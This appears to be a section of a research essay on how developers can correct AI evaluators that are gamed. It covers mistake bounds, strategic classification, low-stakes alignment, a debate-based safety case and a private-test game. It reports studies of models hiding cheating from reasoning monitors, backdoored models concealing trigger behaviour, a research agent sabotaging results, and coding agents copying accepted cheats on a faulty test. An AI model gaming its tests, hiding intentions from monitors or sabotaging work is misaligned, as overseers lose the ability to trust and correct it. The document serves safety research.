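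Cryptographers keep only a key secret and assume that opponents know the method. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI write that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them." Random audits can follow the same rule. Developers can publish the audit rate and the auditors' methods, and choose which outputs to check only after the system has submitted them, so that no training data can contain the choice. They then have to estimate d assuming that the optimizer knows the methods. A staged scenario is harder to protect this way because it works only if the model does not recognize it. Keeping its details private also prevents outside researchers from checking the test.

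## Correcting the evaluator after it has been fooled

After an evaluator accepts a gamed output, an audit that exposes the error can help developers prevent the next one. The third standard of keeping pace, bounded errors, allows an evaluator to make mistakes as long as they stay few and people can undo the damage. Learning theory gives exact limits on the number of mistakes, but only under conditions that an optimizer may be able to violate.

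### At most ten mistakes

Suppose developers have 1,024 candidate evaluators. Each is a fixed rule for approving or rejecting any output, and one is always right, but the developers don't know which. In each round, the developers judge one output and then learn whether their verdict was correct. The *halving algorithm* takes a majority vote among the candidates that have made no errors so far, then drops any that misjudged the output.

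Sutherland and Hu (2025) prove in *Online Learning*, a set of university lecture notes, that this method makes at most log₂ N mistakes with N candidates, or 10 with 1,024. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of the remaining candidates were wrong and are discarded, so at most 512 survive the first mistake, 256 the second, and one the tenth. That one must be the right evaluator, which never misjudges anything and so is never discarded. Developers who instead followed one candidate at a time until it failed might make 1,023 mistakes before they found the right one.

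The proof holds wherever the outputs come from. An optimizer that knows the algorithm and all the candidates can predict every vote and submit only outputs that the majority will misjudge. This works at most ten times, because each success removes at least half of the candidates. A million candidates would raise the limit only to 19. Premises 1 to 4 of the pessimistic argument can be true at the start, but premise 5 eventually fails, because the last correction leaves no errors to exploit.

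The limit depends on how many candidate rules there are. Suppose the right rule is to approve everything above some exact cut-off between 0 and 1. There are infinitely many possible cut-offs, and Sutherland and Hu show that an opponent can force a mistake in every round by always choosing a case halfway between the highest known rejection and the lowest known approval. After 20 rounds the cases differ by less than one part in a million, so these mistakes matter less where near misses do little harm.

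### Outputs that adapt to the evaluator

The halving algorithm also assumes that the developers see each output as it is. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2023) drops this assumption and studies applicants who can change what a judge sees without changing what the judge cares about, for example by opening several credit cards to look more creditworthy.

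In their example, adapted here to eight disguises, a qualified applicant can adopt any of the eight, and each of eight candidate rules approves a different one. If the developers used any single rule, the applicant would adopt the disguise it approves and get through. But in a majority vote, each disguise gets only one vote out of eight, so the applicant is always rejected. The developers learn that they were wrong, but they can't drop any candidate rule because each would have handled this applicant correctly, so they can make the same mistake forever.

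The remedy is to approve an output when even a small share of the candidates would. If each applicant has at most Δ disguises, the threshold is 1/(Δ + 2), and the number of mistakes is at most

(Δ + 2) · ln N

With 1,024 candidates, that is 69 mistakes for 8 disguises and about 6,900 for 1,000. Ahmadi and colleagues also prove that any method without randomness makes at least Δ − 1 mistakes in some cases. A language model can reword a bad output in more ways than anyone could list, so the limit on mistakes may be far too high to be useful. The developers also need a list of the possible disguises, though it may include some that are impossible.

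Randomness can reduce the evaluator's mistakes, but keeping the random choice secret doesn't help here as it did in Freivalds' test. Ahmadi and colleagues get their best results when applicants see which rule the evaluator has drawn before they respond. Two of their methods occasionally approve everyone, so applicants have no reason to disguise themselves and the evaluator sees them as they are. Developers could tolerate these deliberate false acceptances only if they could undo them.

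### When no candidate is right

If every candidate makes some errors, the halving algorithm eventually drops them all. Developers can instead give each candidate a weight and reduce it after an error. Ahmadi and colleagues show that the number of mistakes is then at most

e · (Δ + 2) · (ln N + M)

where e is about 2.72 and M is the number of mistakes the best candidate would have made on its own. With 8 disguises, 1,024 candidates and M = 100, the limit is about 2,900. If the best candidate misjudges 1% of outputs, M keeps growing for as long as the system runs. Developers can hope for a tolerable error rate but not for a last mistake.

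At the top of Cotra's ladder of graders, even the best available evaluator has blind spots. M counts the best candidate's mistakes, including those the optimizer would cause by adapting to it. If the optimizer could game that candidate in every round, M would equal the number of rounds and the limit would be useless. So learning which evaluator is best helps only if that evaluator is already hard to game.

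### When errors go unnoticed

In all these results, the developers learn the truth after each verdict. Suppose instead that they discover each mistake with probability d, whatever kind of mistake it is. In the original example with 1,024 candidates, they still need to discover at most ten mistakes to find the right evaluator, but they make up to 10/d mistakes on average before finding it. That is 100 if they discover one mistake in ten, and 1,000 if they discover one in a hundred. They also can't assume that a verdict was correct just because they haven't discovered a mistake. If they did so after a false acceptance, they would discard the right evaluator for disagreeing with the verdict.

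An optimizer that models its evaluator can do much more damage by choosing mistakes that nobody will discover, such as the theft from the SmartVault. For those mistakes, d is zero and 10/d has no limit.

The pessimistic argument relies mainly on the possibility that some gaming is never discovered. If the truth always came out, whatever revealed it would be a slower but better evaluator, and developers could use it to penalize gaming retroactively. Premises 4 and 6 would then be doubtful even if every fast evaluator had blind spots. Irreversible errors make gaming more harmful but not more rewarding, so they explain why people should worry about a system that games its evaluator, but not why training would produce one.

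### When one error is too many

A limit of ten mistakes gives little protection if each has a 20% chance of causing irreparable harm, because the chance of getting through all ten safely is only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore multiplies the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round instead of adding up errors. The learner never sees these chances and can learn only by asking a mentor what to do before it acts.

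Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a learner either keeps asking the mentor for help at a steady rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would certainly have avoided one. But if the mentor's way of acting belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes, a learner can do almost as well as the mentor. As the number of rounds grows, both its extra risk and the share of rounds in which it asks for help approach zero.

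An evaluator could apply this method by sending unfamiliar outputs to expert investigators before approving them. The method relies on *local generalization*, meaning that what the mentor would do in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. An optimizer could exploit that assumption by producing a harmful output that closely resembles approved ones, so the evaluator would not consult the investigators. The assumption requires only that some description of the situation separates safe cases from harmful ones, but a picture of a diamond can look the same on video as a real diamond, so no description based on the video alone can distinguish them. The investigators would also have to recognize the harm when asked.

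### Low-stakes alignment

Another option is to use AI systems only where no small number of errors can do much harm. Christiano (2021), in *Low stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if people care only about a system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost and k the number of decisions before retraining takes effect. The goal is to keep the total loss over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, to the order of

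ρ · k · √T

Suppose a decision can cost at most $1,000 and retraining lags by 100 decisions. Ignoring constant factors, the average loss is at most $100 per decision over a million decisions and $10 over a hundred million. The system may behave badly whenever its work changes, but retraining corrects it before the losses become large.

This requires that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt their own training or take control of resources from people. The square-root bound has also been proved only for learning problems simpler than those neural networks pose, though Christiano gives informal reasons to expect something similar for them.

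The bound also assumes a training objective that scores decisions correctly. Christiano chose the low-stakes case to set irreversible errors aside and concentrate on finding such an objective, so assuming low stakes doesn't solve the problem of unnoticed errors. He warns that even in a world where every big change takes thousands of small steps, things could get worse "in a thousand tiny pieces", none of which people understand. Retraining can't correct such a decline if the evaluator scores it as progress.

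### A safety case that tolerates errors

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), written for the UK's AI Security Institute, outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre.

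The argument has four main claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play a debate game well.
2. An agent that plays the game well gives correct answers, except in a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a limit ε.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm at that error rate.

To support the third claim, the company uses debates to judge every action the agent takes and retrains the agent on the verdicts after every k steps. A separately trained checker also debates the finished paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every debate.

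The fourth claim depends on how many bad actions successful sabotage requires. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions and ε is 1%, so the agent makes ten errors on average. If errors are independent and sabotage requires at least 30 errors, the chance of success is less than one in a million. If it requires only five, the chance is about 97%.

A strategic agent's errors may not be independent. If the 1% error rate were only an average over 100 runs, the agent could behave perfectly in 99 runs and make all 1,000 errors in the last. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about what each error does, and they require that runs can't influence one another. But they concede that the agent might interfere with the reset, or that copies of the same system might coordinate without communicating.

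In high-stakes settings the third and fourth claims both fail, because the agent may do the damage before any retraining. Buhl and colleagues suggest judging candidate actions before the agent carries them out, but they don't expect this to solve the problem completely. Even in the low-stakes setting, nobody yet knows how to guarantee that the agent isn't holding back its best strategies during training, or how much systematic error human judges introduce. A paper could also mislead readers without containing a false statement. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques".

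### Widening what the evaluator covers

Correcting an evaluator requires learning about failures it missed. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this problem as a game between an evaluator that publishes scores and a company that trains its model to score well. In the game, society cares about many tasks, but the evaluator knows only some of them. If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of test tasks, the company has no reason to train on anything else, even if no test questions leak.

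A private test can work better. When the evaluator draws its tasks at random and keeps them secret, the company's best plan is to train on everything it thinks might come up. That may include tasks the evaluator has never heard of, because the company may overestimate how much the evaluator knows.

The advantage fades as the company sees more results, much as a hidden test becomes less reliable under adaptive queries. But here the company learns which kinds of task the evaluator uses, so new questions of the same kinds don't restore the advantage. With 400 tasks in all, the theoretical limit on the harm after 100 rounds reaches half its maximum if four tasks are revealed per round, and 89% of its maximum if 32 are revealed.

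The evaluator can recover by finding neglected tasks and shifting its tests towards them. If each correction replaces a tenth of the test distribution, the part of the limit due to the original bias falls by about 90% in 22 rounds, though some error remains because the evaluator finds gaps by chance. Truong and colleagues simulated this with data from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions, giving the evaluator access to only four of eight underlying skills. The company's training drifted steadily further from what society needed when the evaluator made no corrections, but with correction the drift peaked and then shrank.

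In the model, the evaluator is most likely to find the gaps where its tests fall furthest short. User complaints might work this way for visible failures, such as poor answers in a neglected language, but they would not reveal a well-concealed backdoor. Slow updates are another problem. HELM, a well-known set of language-model evaluations, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers elsewhere produced hundreds each year. Truong and colleagues find that the worst policy is to reveal many tasks and update rarely, as many benchmarks do.

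### Evaluators trained alongside the model

Developers could correct the evaluator faster by training it together with the model. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes the extreme case, in which one model both writes answers and judges them. The evaluator then never falls behind the model, but the two can drift together "into shared shortcuts" if nothing outside the loop corrects them. The survey cites experiments with a method called URPO, in which the model's self-generated rewards often failed to produce a reliable judge, and the method still needed preference data from people.

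Another method in the survey, APO, trains the reward model and the language model against each other. The reward model learns to give the language model's latest outputs lower scores, while the language model learns to raise them, without new human labels at every step. This should find weaknesses faster than waiting for people to report them. However, the reward model still needs examples of good outputs to compare against, and those reflect the blind spots of whoever chose them. The iterated reward-model experiments by Wolf and colleagues avoided this problem by using a larger model as the ground truth.

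Correction can also lower d, the chance that anyone discovers the next mistake. In their survey, Wang and colleagues describe two studies in which this happened. Baker and colleagues used a monitor to read models' reasoning during coding tasks, and it detected cheating better than a monitor that saw only the models' actions. But when they made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, models learned to keep cheating without writing down their intentions. Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models to misbehave when they saw a certain trigger. Further training against the bad behaviour sometimes taught the models to recognize the trigger more precisely and hide the behaviour better.

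### How much time correction has

A false acceptance can spread before anyone corrects it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete.

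When the agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Seeing one accepted cheat was usually enough to make an agent cheat. These agents could see the evaluator's error and a way to exploit it in the record, so they did not need to predict the error.

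Catching a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. In another, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission, but they can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the faulty test.

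Warnings worked much better before a cheat was accepted than afterward. After a warning from an honest agent, 20% of agents cheated when the record showed a cheat without a verdict, and 82% cheated when it showed the same cheat as accepted. In a separate experiment without verdicts, the number of cheats among 80 agents fell from 61 with no warning to 12 with one warning and 2 with two.

Vaid also placed a single persistent cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Among the 191 agents whose behaviour the experimenter had not fixed in advance, the share that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Warnings from honest agents held the share at 12%.

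When agents share a record, safety arguments that treat errors as independent run into a problem. In the example research run with 1,000 actions, 30 errors were extremely unlikely because each was a separate accident. If many agents share a record, one accepted cheat could lead to 30 within a few rounds, before any retraining. In Christiano's terms, the number of decisions before retraining stays the same, but far more of them go wrong. Vaid therefore recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might also help, but nobody has tested this.

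Resets seem to limit the spread of cheating. Agents that continued to a second problem in the same conversation cheated on it 70% of the time if they had earlier seen a cheat accepted, and 32% of the time if they had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. This gives some support to Buhl and colleagues' proposal to reset the data centre between runs.

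How far cheating spreads also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, tested only programming tasks and never changed the models' weights. If developers trained later models on a record that contained accepted cheats, deleting the record would no longer be enough to undo the error.
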